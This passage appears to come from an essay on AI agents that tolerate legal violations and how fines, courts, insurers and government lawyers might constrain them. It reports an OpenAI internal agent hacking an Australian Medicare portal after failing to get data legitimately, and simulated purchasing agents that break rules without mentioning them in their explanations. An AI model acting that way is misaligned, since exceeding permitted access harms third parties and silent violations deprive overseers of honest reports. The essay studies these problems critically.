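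The city sets each reduced fine to match what fleets pay on average when they contest their tickets, so the program is supposed to change only the paperwork. The New York City Department of Finance's *Annual Report of New York City Parking Tickets and Camera Violations* (2025) can be used to check this for double parking. The table covers tickets written by officers outside the special Midtown rule in the year to June 2025. The amounts per ticket come from dividing the report's totals.

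| | Fleets that waived hearings | Fleets that could contest |
|---|---|---|
| Double-parking tickets | 58,113 | 33,867 |
| Share of all their tickets | 7.9% | 3.5% |
| Owed per ticket after reductions | $73 | $79 |
| Share of the amount owed that they had paid | 99.7% | 71.9% |
| Collected per ticket | $73 | $57 |

The discount is therefore smaller than it looks. Fleets that kept their right to a hearing owed only slightly more per ticket than fleets that gave it up, because about half the value of the double-parking fines they disputed was dismissed. The city had also collected less from them by September.

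The difference in the second row troubles the program's critics more. A trucking consultant told Streetsblog New York City that fleets outside the program double-park less because they have to prove at a hearing that they were making a quick delivery. That may be part of the reason, but speed cameras near schools produced a quarter of those fleets' tickets, which lowers every other category's share. Without those tickets, the share for double parking rises to 4.7 percent, still well below the enrolled fleets' share. The fleets that double-park most also have the most reason to enrol, so the figures can't show that the program causes the double parking.

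Two public comments on a 2026 change to the program warned that it would increase double parking. The city disagreed in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2026), reasoning that an average fine creates no additional incentive to commit violations. That is true of the average fleet, but not of a company whose agent plans plainly illegal stops. Such a company would lose almost every hearing and pay $115, so the $73 fine is a discount and a reason to join. A company that stops only where the law allows could instead contest its tickets and win most of them.

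The 2026 change lets companies with more than 500 outstanding tickets enrol tickets they received before they joined. Assemblyman Jeffrey Dinowitz objected that neither he nor the local community boards had heard about it, but the city replied that it had notified the boards. The Trucking Association of New York (2026) supported much of the rule and wrote that its members use the program to "manage compliance in an efficient and predictable manner", where "compliance" seems to mean paying on time more than parking legally.

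The city refuses the discount for 21 violations it considers important for safety, including blocking a cycle lane or a fire hydrant. In the invented example, the full $115 fine would still have an expected cost of 58 cents per stop, less than the $1.50 saved. A compliance officer would probably still forbid stops in cycle lanes, for fear of a lawsuit after a crash, but allow ordinary double parking. The threshold would then depend on the company's liability, much as a threshold set by a developer depends on the developer's liability.

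### A complete record of every choice

A driver who double-parks leaves almost no evidence unless an officer happens to pass, but the routing agent can record every stop it planned, the legal parking spaces it rejected, and the rule it expected the driver to break. That record changes the situation for nearly everyone at the company.

Directors who receive a report of the agents' violations will find it much harder to claim ignorance. Knowledge is the hardest thing to prove in a case like Massey's, and a quarterly report with the line "1.5 million double-parked stops" proves it in a way that a log on a server doesn't. Directors could ask not to receive such a report, but if the violations are serious enough, a board that has arranged not to hear about them risks liability under *Caremark*. It is safer for directors to read the report and reduce the number of violations, which is roughly what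 the law is meant to encourage.

The record also helps the company when a stop was legal. To use New York's exception for quick deliveries, the company has to show that there was no free space nearby, which it could do if the agent had saved the state of the kerb at the time. The company would then contest the tickets for lawful stops and pay the rest. But the same record would include the illegal stops that no officer saw, perhaps 199 for every ticket, and a company that keeps entries for hearings will find it hard to explain why it deleted those.

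In the purchasing simulation, 96 percent of 6,743 violations came with an explanation that at least mentioned the rule, so a reviewer could have found them by reading the explanations. In the other 4 percent, the agent recommended the cheap supplier without mentioning the rule. Two of the most compliant models, Mistral Small and Qwen 3.5 Flash, had the highest rates of these silent violations, at 7.4 and 6.6 percent. A company that chooses an agent for its compliance could therefore get one whose rare violations are harder to catch. Auditors should compare the agent's routes with a map of legal spaces instead of relying on its explanations to reveal violations.

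Review can also prevent violations if it happens early enough. When the simulated user asked the assistant to double-check after a violation, it often switched to a certified supplier. Most models that had complied at first kept their answer when asked to double-check. A second automated check before the vans leave would cost the delivery company very little.

The compliance officer could go further and publish the number of double-parked stops on each street every month. The city and the residents would then know what the threshold allows. But the figures would make stricter rules more likely, and the company's competitors would publish nothing, so the company will probably keep the log private until a lawsuit or an investigation forces its release.

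## Courts deciding after the fact

A lawsuit could force the delivery company to hand over its log of double-parked stops. A judge would then decide whether the stops broke the law and what the company owed for them. Nobody sets a threshold in advance, so the agent, or whoever built it, acts on a guess about what a court would hold.

Courts already set some thresholds after the fact. No statute fixes how many minutes a spill may stay on a shop floor, but a shopkeeper mops it up because a customer who slips might sue. Eastland (October 2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, which leaves open who pays. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, thinks the approach could work, but only if the law changes. Rossini (2026),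 in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

### Predicting the judge

O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for an agent to predict how a court would decide than to rely on its own reading of statutes and cases, because prediction ties the agent to a human institution whose job is to settle disputes about the law. They worry that an agent relying on its own reading might reach radically unorthodox conclusions, and that its readiness to act on them could destabilise the legal order. The predictive approach goes back to Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1897 that a legal duty is nothing but a prediction of what a court will do to someone who breaches it.

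Holmes's version leaves room for the same calculation that turns a parking fine into a price, with a lawsuit in place of the ticket. A company that cares only about liability tolerates a violation whenever

g > r × p × D

Here g is the gain, r is the chance that somebody sues and takes the case to judgment, p is the chance that the court then finds a violation, and D is what the company would have to pay. For the van with the overdue brake inspection, p was 0.9. If keeping the van off the road for a day costs $600, r is one in a thousand and D is $500,000, the expected cost of sending it out is only $450, so the company sends it out. A law-following agent should ignore r and D and predict only what a court would hold if it heard the case with all the facts.

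A capable agent might also influence the outcome by bribing a juror, hiding evidence, or persuading the president to issue a pardon. These tactics make an adverse judgment less likely but don't make the conduct lawful, so O'Keefe and colleagues want the agent to leave them out of its predictions. They compare the agent to a federal judge applying state law. If the state's courts haven't settled a point, the judge makes an "Erie guess", named after a 1938 Supreme Court case, about how the state's highest court would rule. The judge may consider that court's past decisions, but not whether its swing justice is easily bribed.

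The comparison handles bribery well, but companies can also improve their odds lawfully, by hiring better lawyers or dragging a case out until the other side runs out of money. Unlike a judge making an Erie guess, a deployer has a stake in the result and so has a reason to count these advantages. The agent should probably assume that both sides have equally good lawyers and enough money to finish the case.

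Some questions never reach a court, which O'Keefe and colleagues consider perhaps the most important practical limit. Their example is the many rules that bind the executive branch but that nobody is in a position to litigate. Questions about parking law also rarely reach a court, because hardly anyone bothers to litigate them.

Even a perfect prediction of how a court would rule gives only p in p × s ≤ c. A court would certainly find that a plainly illegal double-parked stop broke the law, so p is 1, but that doesn't settle whether the agent should tolerate the stop. Judges decide whether conduct was unlawful and what remedy follows. The remedy gives a rough idea of s, since a court that awards one dollar presumably thinks the harm was slight, but no judge sets the threshold c.

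### Rules written early and standards filled in late

The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow gave the standard account of when to leave a law's content to courts. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, defines a rule as a law that gets its content before people act, and a standard as one that gets it afterwards. "No double parking within 100 feet of a free space" is a rule, while "no unreasonable obstruction of traffic" is a standard. This definition doesn't depend on how detailed the law is, and Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats detail and timing as separate choices.

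A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because somebody has to study the problem first. A standard takes more work to use, because everyone who wants to obey it must work out what it requires, and a court must do so again if there is a dispute. Rules therefore take less work overall for conduct that happens often and in much the same way. For rare and varied conduct, deciding after the fact takes less work because nobody has to research situations that may never arise.

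Suppose a city would spend $300,000 to study its kerbs and write a parking rule, but nothing to adopt a vague standard. Checking a stop against the rule would cost an agent one cent of computing, while researching and weighing it under the standard would cost ten cents. Over six million stops a year, the standard would cost $540,000 more to apply, so the rule would pay for itself in under seven months. For an agent that helps with a single unusual merger, the standard is cheaper, because its deployer can buy a $20,000 legal opinion and no legislature needs to write a rule for the occasion.

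Agents shift this balance somewhat towards standards, because they can read thousands of court decisions for very little money. But until a court first rules on "unreasonable obstruction", the phrase has no settled meaning for them to find. A wrong guess also spreads further, since a fleet that shares one agent repeats it at every address.

The Institute for Law & AI's workshop notes describe research on how jurors and language models judge whether failing to take a precaution was negligent. Both gave much more weight to how common the precaution was than to its cost or effectiveness, contrary to what most scholars recommend. An agent that predicts a jury's verdict might therefore tolerate double parking because every delivery company does it, and it could well be right about the verdict.

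### Violations too small to sue over

Courts fill in a standard only when someone brings them a case, and nobody will bring one over the typical tolerated violation. A driver who waits three minutes behind a van loses about $1 of time, at the $20 an hour assumed earlier. Filing a civil case in federal court costs $405, before any lawyer's fee.

Most lawsuits end without a trial. The legal scholar Marc Galanter found that trials resolved 1.8 percent of federal civil cases in 2002, down from 11.5 percent in 1962. Judges decide legal questions in many other cases by ruling on written motions, but settlements usually leave the legal questions undecided. Galanter argued in 1974 that organisations which are often in court can settle the cases they expect to lose and fight those likely to produce a helpful precedent. An agent that learns the law from published decisions therefore learns from a sample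 of cases that frequent defendants helped select.

Courts can excuse trivial violations under an old maxim that the law doesn't concern itself with trifles. American judges have used it since the 1940s to excuse employers from paying for odd minutes of work. Douglas Troester, a shift supervisor at Starbucks in California, spent four to ten minutes a day closing the store after clocking out. Over 17 months he worked 12 hours and 50 minutes this way, worth $102.67 at the minimum wage. A federal trial court thought the amount too small to matter. In 2018 the California Supreme Court held that the state's wage law did not excuse Starbucks, because the extra work was a regular part of the job. It also noted that technology had made small amounts of time easier to record.

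That reasoning fits the routing agent closely, since its violations are also small, regular and easy to record. It shows that a court can consider the total when a violation recurs, whereas a per-act cutoff applies to each violation separately. But Troester knew who owed him the money, and a wage statute entitled him to it. He also waited six years for the answer after suing in 2012.

### Two opposite rulings on a shopping agent

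Perplexity, an AI startup, released a web browser called Comet in 2025 with an optional agent that can shop for the user. The agent takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow such agents in its store. Perplexity released the agent anyway, and chose not to send the identifying text that would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

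Amazon sued over an AI shopping agent in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 the trial judge called it a close question but sided with Amazon and ordered the agent's shopping on the site to stop. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the judge found that an agent may break the law by entering a user's account on a site that forbids agents, even with the user's permission. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case, so the agent could keep shopping.

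In August, three Ninth Circuit judges lifted the order in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). They reasoned that the federal law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, meaning a person or a company, and that the agent is only a tool. In their view, the shopper uses that tool to enter Amazon's computers, since Perplexity's own servers never communicate with Amazon's. The judges also read the statute narrowly because it is mainly a criminal law, and they worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary shoppers into accomplices. In September, the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the agent, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

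A developer had very little basis for predicting this outcome. The judges wrote that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for an agent's acts. The parties relied most on two precedents, one favouring each side. In 2016 Facebook won against a company that kept sending messages through its users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. In 2022 a trial judge refused to extend the hacking law to a browser extension that passively collected data Facebook had already sent to its users. The shopping agent did more than the extension but had less direct contact with the website than the company that sent the messages.

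Suppose an agent scored this violation at 10 for seriousness and used the earlier cutoff of 5. With p at 0.7 after the March ruling, it would have stopped shopping on Amazon. With p at 0.2 after the August ruling, it would have started again, even though Congress hadn't changed the statute. Kieran McCarthy had called the March decision "a shockingly poor effort", according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog, so some lawyers may have expected the reversal. An agent that treated the trial court's ruling as final would have withheld a probably lawful service for five months.

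The August decision is also narrower than a developer would like, because the judges limited it to the word "access" and to the technology described in the filings. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and whether a company with more control over its agent would count as entering the website itself. A company whose agent runs in a browser on its own servers may well count. Amazon can still forbid agents in its terms of service, so an agent that shops there has to decide, without guidance from the court, whether to tolerate a breach of contract.

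In June 2026 a German court took a rather different view of responsibility, holding Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejecting the defence that users can check the information themselves (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). The two cases don't contradict each other, because they involve different laws and products. But if an agent works in both countries, whoever is responsible for its conduct in one may not be responsible for it in the other.

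### Copying first and asking later

The companies that trained language models on copyrighted books and articles also predicted that courts would accept the copying as fair use, an American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

The first major ruling on whether training AI on copyrighted text is fair use took almost five years. In May 2020 Thomson Reuters sued ROSS Intelligence, a startup that had used summaries from the Westlaw legal database to train its own search tool. Judge Stephanos Bibas left the fair use question to a jury in 2023, but in February 2025 he decided it himself and rejected the defence. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, also rejected it in September 2026 but distinguished the tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). ROSS had shut down in early 2021, before any of these rulings,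 blaming the cost of the lawsuit.

In June 2025, two judges in the same federal district ruled two days apart in cases about language models. William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, Meta, but mainly because the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments, and he wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Anthropic then settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, less than one percent of its valuation at the time, so no appeals court ruled on them.

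A developer who had refused to copy anything until the courts answered would have lost years to competitors who didn't wait. If Alsup is right, much of the copying it gave up was lawful. Chhabria's view would mean that its competitors built their businesses on violations, but a judge is now unlikely to make them start over. Either way, late decisions favor companies that act first and put those that choose a cautious threshold at a disadvantage.

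### Eighty-three days before the government knew

Courts can't rule on a violation that nobody notices. In June 2026, OpenAI was using an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. On June 19, it instead hacked into a government portal for Medicare statistics and took both public and non-public data.

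Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of runs. On September 10, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public. Staff found the message a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

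Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach later that month and said it had occurred on July 18. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies had missed the intrusion. The deputy prime minister called the data "not particularly sensitive", and the government said no personal information was involved.

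This case was unusually well suited to enforcement after the fact. The victim was a national government with its own cybersecurity agencies, and the company responsible kept detailed records and could afford any fine. Even so, the government found out only because OpenAI told it. A small business with the same weakness in its website might never have found out.

It is also unclear how a court would decide such a case. Hacking offences usually require intent, OpenAI says its models did things the company didn't intend, and nobody can prosecute an AI agent. The Institute for Law & AI had already raised this problem in its workshop notes. If an agent uses criminal means to carry out an innocuous command, it may be unjust to hold the person who gave the command fully responsible, which leaves a gap in liability.

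In November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). These include considering mandatory reporting of AI incidents within a fixed time and options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Australia already has an offence of failing to prevent foreign bribery, which excuses companies that had adequate procedures. If an AI offence had a similar defence, courts would have to judge developers' safeguards, and paperwork might satisfy them as easily as it has in employment cases. The government didn't publish the review's findings, whereas a trial would have made at least some of them public.

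### Who gets a hearing

Courts have some advantages over developers, regulators and compliance officers. Neither side employs the judge, and an American federal judge serves for life. SEC staff could stop answering companies' letters, but a judge has to decide a case that is properly before the court. The judge must also listen to the party that claims harm, which no developer has to do.

The *Perplexity* appeal is a strong example of these advantages. The judges gave their reasons in 21 pages that anyone can read and dispute. Seven sets of outside groups, including civil liberties organisations, retailers, news publishers and airlines, took part as friends of the court.

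But both parties to that appeal could pay for a year of litigation. ROSS couldn't, and most people harmed by an agent's minor violations have far less money than ROSS did. When the government uses the agent, the odds are worse because official immunity blocks many suits. A threshold set by lawsuits will therefore protect people roughly in proportion to what they can spend on lawyers.

Workshop participants disagreed about whether liability would give private companies enough reason to use lawful agents. Some were optimistic about adapting the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' conduct. Others pointed to insurance. A company with insurance doesn't pay most claims itself, so liability makes it more careful only if the insurer charges more for risky conduct or helps reduce the risk. In cybersecurity, which resembles AI in some ways, insurers seem not to have improved their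 customers' security practices, according to the workshop notes. Insurers have begun to sell policies specifically for AI, but they still have little data on which agents cause losses.

If the delivery company pays a fixed premium for each van, one more double-parked stop adds nothing to its insurance bill, even if the stop makes a crash slightly more likely. An insurer with access to the agent's log could charge for each stop, and more for stops beside a cycle lane. That would be a finer threshold than a court is likely to produce. But the charge would reflect only the harms that people successfully claim for, so the company would still pay nothing for the delays it causes.

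A court can also cancel some of what an agent has done. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that if a lawless agent tricks someone into a bad contract, the victim should be able to void it. Cancellation is attractive because it removes the gain without requiring proof of what the agent intended. It suits agents that buy, sell and sign things, but it can't undo harms such as blocking traffic for three minutes.

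### One ruling for every agent

If agents act on predictions of what courts will hold, a single surprising decision can change the behaviour of all of them at once. This can spread an honest judge's mistakes. O'Keefe and colleagues expect it also to increase the pressure on judges, because anyone who persuaded one judge would gain control over a great deal of conduct.

Trial judges had blocked an executive order on birthright citizenship nationwide. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that they probably lacked the power to protect people who weren't parties to the case. Judges can still protect many people through a class action, and within two weeks a judge in New Hampshire had blocked the same order for a nationwide class.

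*CASA* limits what a judge can order, but an agent may respond to a ruling that doesn't order it to do anything. A federal trial court's decision doesn't bind other judges, or even the same judge in a later case. A lawyer in Florida can read a ruling from Oregon, think it wrong and advise a client to carry on. If a developer configures its agents to treat the newest ruling as the law, they will all change their behavior the same day, even without an injunction.

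O'Keefe and colleagues propose that a panel of trial judges, drawn at random from around the country, should be the first to hear any dispute about the law governing these agents. They cite certain election cases, which already go to three judges because the public needs to accept the result. How much a panel helps depends on how common the mistake is among judges. The table assumes that three judges vote independently and the majority decides.

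| Share of judges who hold the mistaken view | Chance that one random judge gets it wrong | Chance that a panel gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% |

A panel protects well against eccentric judges but makes a wrong decision slightly more likely if most judges share the same error. Real judges also discuss cases and influence each other, so the benefit is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The random draw may matter more than the number of judges, because a national draw would stop plaintiffs from choosing their judge. Plaintiffs in the United States can sometimes file in a courthouse where one judge hears nearly every case, which raises the chance of getting that judge from one in several hundred to almost certain.

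The *Perplexity* case suggests that ordinary appeals already serve some of the same purpose. One trial judge ruled against the agent, the appeals court suspended the order, and three judges lifted it within five months. Appeals usually take longer, though, and the losing party has to be able to afford one.

The proposal suits federal questions, such as what the hacking law means for agents, better than local law. A national panel interpreting a city's parking code would have to predict how the state's highest court would read it (an "Erie guess") without knowing the city. Few parking disputes could get into federal court anyway.

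Developers could reduce the problem without any new law by having agents give each ruling the weight lawyers give it. A trial court's decision would move p a little, and a decision by a state's highest court would settle that state's law. Agents in different states would then sometimes behave differently, as people do now. But the developer would choose the weights, and a developer whose customers dislike a ruling has a reason to discount it. O'Keefe and colleagues want a way to tell whether an agent is interpreting the law in good faith or only rationalising. A record of each prediction and the cases behind it would help, if someone outside the company could inspect it.

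### Double parking in court

Most double-parking cases would never reach a judge. In New York City's 2025 figures, about 63 percent of the fleets' double-parking tickets went to companies that had waived their right to a hearing. In the remaining cases, a hearing officer can decide whether one van qualified for the quick-delivery exception at one stop, but that decision gives very little guidance on the other six million stops.

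The driver stuck behind the van would probably lose a lawsuit. Blocking a public street is a classic public nuisance, but a private person can usually sue over one only for an injury different in kind from everybody else's. In 2001 New York's highest court applied this rule to businesses that had lost income when construction accidents closed streets in midtown Manhattan. It ruled that they couldn't sue for public nuisance because the whole neighbourhood had suffered in the same way.

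A cyclist who swerved around the van and fell would have a much better claim. In New York, breaking a city traffic rule is evidence of negligence, though not proof, and the agent's log would show which legal spaces it had passed over. The insurer would probably settle, and no court would rule on double parking. After a few such claims, the insurer might insist on no stops beside cycle lanes. The workshop notes mention a proposal to call an AI system unreasonable if it causes injuries more often than humans and AIs doing the same thing. Under that test, a fleet could double both its stops and the injuries it causes and still pass, because the number of injuries per stop would stay the same.

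The city could sue over all six million stops. It wouldn't need to show a special injury, and it could ask a judge to limit the company's total, which the other plaintiffs can't easily do. The judge would most likely take the number from the city's proposal or a settlement. Before an appeals court ruled, the agent would plan about 4.5 million more double-parked stops if the case moved as fast as *Perplexity*, or about 38 million if it moved at the pace of the ROSS case.

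## When the government deploys the agent

When the delivery company's vans block a street, the city can write tickets, tighten the parking rule or sue. If the government runs the agent, the state that gives the orders also passes the law and interprets it, and it can decide not to enforce the law against its own agent, which the delivery company can't do.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan have no strong view on how to regulate private companies' agents, since police and lawsuits can deal with much of the harm. But they insist on law-following agents for a government's most coercive work, such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment. One of their examples is a tax agent that picks political opponents for audits. A human official who did this might leave an email or confide in a colleague. A loyal agent might leave no record of a conscious decision, so its victims would have no evidence to show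 a court.

### Why lawsuits deter officials less

Someone who sues an American official for damages usually has to show that earlier cases clearly established the conduct as unlawful. Few earlier cases concern AI agents, so the first victims of a new practice will often lose. Even when victims win, the official seldom pays. The law professor Joanna Schwartz found in 2014 that governments paid 99.98 percent of the money plaintiffs recovered in civil rights suits against police. In criminal cases, the president can pardon federal officials, and since *Trump v. United States* (2024) former presidents have had broad immunity for their own official acts.

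In her dissent in that case, Justice Sonia Sotomayor imagined a president who orders the Navy's SEAL Team Six to assassinate a rival. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan point out that the team would still have a legal duty to refuse. They cite the law professor Jack Goldsmith, who considers the threat of criminal punishment for subordinates a very powerful check on the executive branch. Replacing the team with AI henchmen, which don't fear prison, would remove that check and leave the president's immunity in place.

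According to the Institute for Law & AI, few scholars at the Cambridge workshop disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than its human ones. Governments already use other tools to prevent lawless action, including injunctions, oaths, careful hiring and rules that require several people to approve a decision. A law-following agent would be another, but only if the officials whose orders it might refuse can't set its violation threshold.

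### The lawyers who bind the executive branch

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a group of roughly two dozen lawyers in the US Justice Department, answers legal questions from the White House and federal agencies. By long custom, its opinions bind the executive branch unless the attorney general or the president overrules them. The president nominates its head and the Senate confirms the choice, although acting heads sometimes serve for long periods. The office hears only from other parts of the government, so nobody argues the other side, and it keeps many of its opinions secret.

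The arrangement has a sensible purpose. Without it, the army and the FBI could act on contradictory readings of the same statute, each choosing the one that suited it. President Trump reinforced the arrangement in February 2025 with an executive order that makes the president's and the attorney general's legal opinions binding on all executive branch employees in their official work.

An AI agent isn't an employee, so that order doesn't obviously apply to it. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask whether a law requiring the government's agents to be law-following would intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. They believe there are good arguments that it wouldn't, but they want the case to be airtight because the current Supreme Court is receptive to broad claims of executive power. One such argument is that Congress pays for the government's tools and can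 refuse to fund one that lacks a safety feature. An opponent could reply that an agent that rejects the president's reading of the law is no longer a tool, because it acts like a subordinate whom the president can't overrule.

The two sides could agree on many cases. An agent can accept the president's reading where the law is unsettled and still refuse to do what a court has specifically forbidden. The hardest orders are those that no court has ruled on and that the government's lawyers have defended with an answer the agent finds unconvincing.

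### General Rennick's memo

Davidson (2026), in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, imagines General Rennick, who commands an American army corps of autonomous vehicles, drones and robots through one AI system. Rennick tells the system that foreign intelligence has compromised the civilian government. He orders it to secure the Capitol, the White House and the Pentagon, jam Congress's communications and disperse protesters. A law-following agent should refuse, as a human soldier should.

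In a harder version, Rennick also shows the agent an authentic OLC memo concluding that the deployment would be lawful under the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use troops inside the country in some emergencies. The agent finds the memo's reasoning unsound. It has no other evidence that anyone has invoked the Act, and it doesn't know that OLC's new head is an associate of Rennick's. Davidson deliberately offers no solution.

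The agent can check much of an order's legality without challenging OLC's reading of the law. The Insurrection Act gives its powers to the president, not to a general, and requires the president to issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse. A memo concluding that a deployment would be lawful doesn't show that the president ordered one, so the agent can ask to see the proclamation and for confirmation from the White House. It can also check whether the memo covers the whole order, since permission to deploy troops doesn't include permission to jam Congress's communications.

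If the president has issued the proclamation, the agent has to decide how much weight to give the memo. The rule p × s ≤ c gives one answer if the agent treats the memo as evidence about the law. Suppose that before reading the memo, the agent puts p, the probability that the deployment is illegal, at 0.9, and that OLC approves nearly every lawful plan put to it and one unlawful plan in 50. The approval then lowers p to about 0.15.

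For an ordinary dispute, such as how an agency may spend a grant, that would be enough for the agent to proceed. If the violation scores 20 for seriousness, p × s falls from 18 to 3, below the cutoff of 5. But overthrowing the government belongs on the protected list, where the agent stops if p exceeds one in a thousand. OLC would have to approve fewer than one unlawful plan in about 9,000 to get p that low, and no legal office is that reliable. These numbers are invented, but they show how an agent could defer to official lawyers on most questions and still refuse Rennick.

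The executive branch would reject the premise that the agent should estimate the probability of a violation when the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) has approved an action. By its custom, an OLC opinion settles the law for everyone in the branch, so an authentic memo reduces that probability to zero.

The best argument for deferring is easier to see when the president was right. In September 1957, after Arkansas's governor had used the National Guard to keep nine black students out of a high school in Little Rock, President Eisenhower sent the 101st Airborne Division to protect them. Segregationists called the deployment illegal, and the attorney general defended it in a formal opinion. If the division had consisted of agents trained to doubt such opinions, the students' safety could have depended on how a private company had trained its model to interpret the Insurrection Act. A mistaken interpretation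 would also have affected every unit at once. An enemy could disable an army without fighting it if they learned to convince the agents that lawful orders were illegal.

The best argument for refusing is that a wrong refusal is usually easier to correct than wrongly obeying. If the agent wrongly refuses, the president can send human troops or order a legal review, and loses hours or days. If it wrongly helps with a coup, there may be no independent court left to correct it. A coup normally requires the cooperation of thousands of soldiers, any of whom can refuse, but if agents obey every authentic memo, the plotters need only one cooperative lawyer. An order to occupy one's own legislature can almost always wait for a check, even though delay can be deadly on a battlefield. The case for refusing Rennick's order is clearly better than the case for obeying it.

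American military law lets soldiers assume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, for example because it directs them to commit a crime. That standard was meant for people who don't have legal references at hand. An agent that has read every reported case will find far more illegality obvious, so it would refuse more often under the same standard. Whoever sets the agent's threshold would have to decide whether "patently" means obvious to an ordinary soldier or to a legal expert.

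### The interrogation memos of 2002

On August 1, 2002, OLC's head, Jay Bybee, signed two memos on the interrogation of suspected terrorists. A federal statute makes it a crime for officials to inflict severe pain on prisoners abroad. In one memo, Bybee argued that physical pain was severe only if it was comparable to the pain of a serious injury such as organ failure, a definition he drew from statutes about health benefits. He also argued that the ban might be unconstitutional if it interfered with interrogations ordered by the president in wartime. In the other memo, he approved ten methods, including waterboarding, for a prisoner named Abu Zubaydah. The CIA waterboarded Abu Zubaydah at least 83 times that month.

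An agent that deferred to OLC would have taken part, but one that relied on its own reading might well have refused, because other lawyers who examined the definition memo rejected it. Jack Goldsmith, who by then headed OLC, withdrew the memo soon after it leaked in June 2004. Harold Koh, the dean of Yale Law School, told the Senate that it was perhaps the most clearly erroneous legal opinion he had ever read.

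The withdrawal had limited effect. OLC published a replacement in December 2004 and stated in a footnote that its earlier conclusions about the treatment of detainees would have been the same under the new standard. It approved waterboarding again in 2005 and did not withdraw the techniques memo until April 2009, so an agent that waited for OLC to correct itself would have waited more than six years.

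The memos also protected the people who relied on them. In 2005 Congress gave interrogators a defence based partly on good-faith reliance on legal advice. In 2009 the Justice Department said it would not prosecute anyone who had stayed within that advice. Its ethics office found that Bybee, by then a federal appeals judge, and John Yoo, the memos' main drafter, had committed professional misconduct. A senior official overruled the finding, and the department did not discipline either lawyer.

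Judging OLC only by its most notorious work would be unfair. In March 2004 it concluded that part of a secret surveillance program lacked a legal basis, and the Justice Department refused to certify the program. President Bush renewed it anyway, then agreed to change it when senior officials, including the director of the FBI, prepared to resign. OLC's objection prevailed because people the president needed were willing to leave. An agent can't resign, but it could have a similar effect by refusing.

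Humans could also decline to act on the memos without declaring them wrong. The FBI's leadership kept its agents out of the CIA's harsh interrogations without having to win the legal argument, because the memos permitted the techniques but didn't require anyone to use them. An AI agent's designers could likewise let it decline acts that official lawyers merely permit.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

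The question of who may limit a government's AI reached the courts in 2026. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than its commercial customers, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example. But it always banned the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. Both bans were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see how the military used the model. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

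That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose. The disagreement was therefore mainly about who would make the final decision on how Claude could be used.

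On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. On February 24 he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the bans. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is essential. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

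The next day, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal designation, dated March 3, relied on a risk assessment by Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

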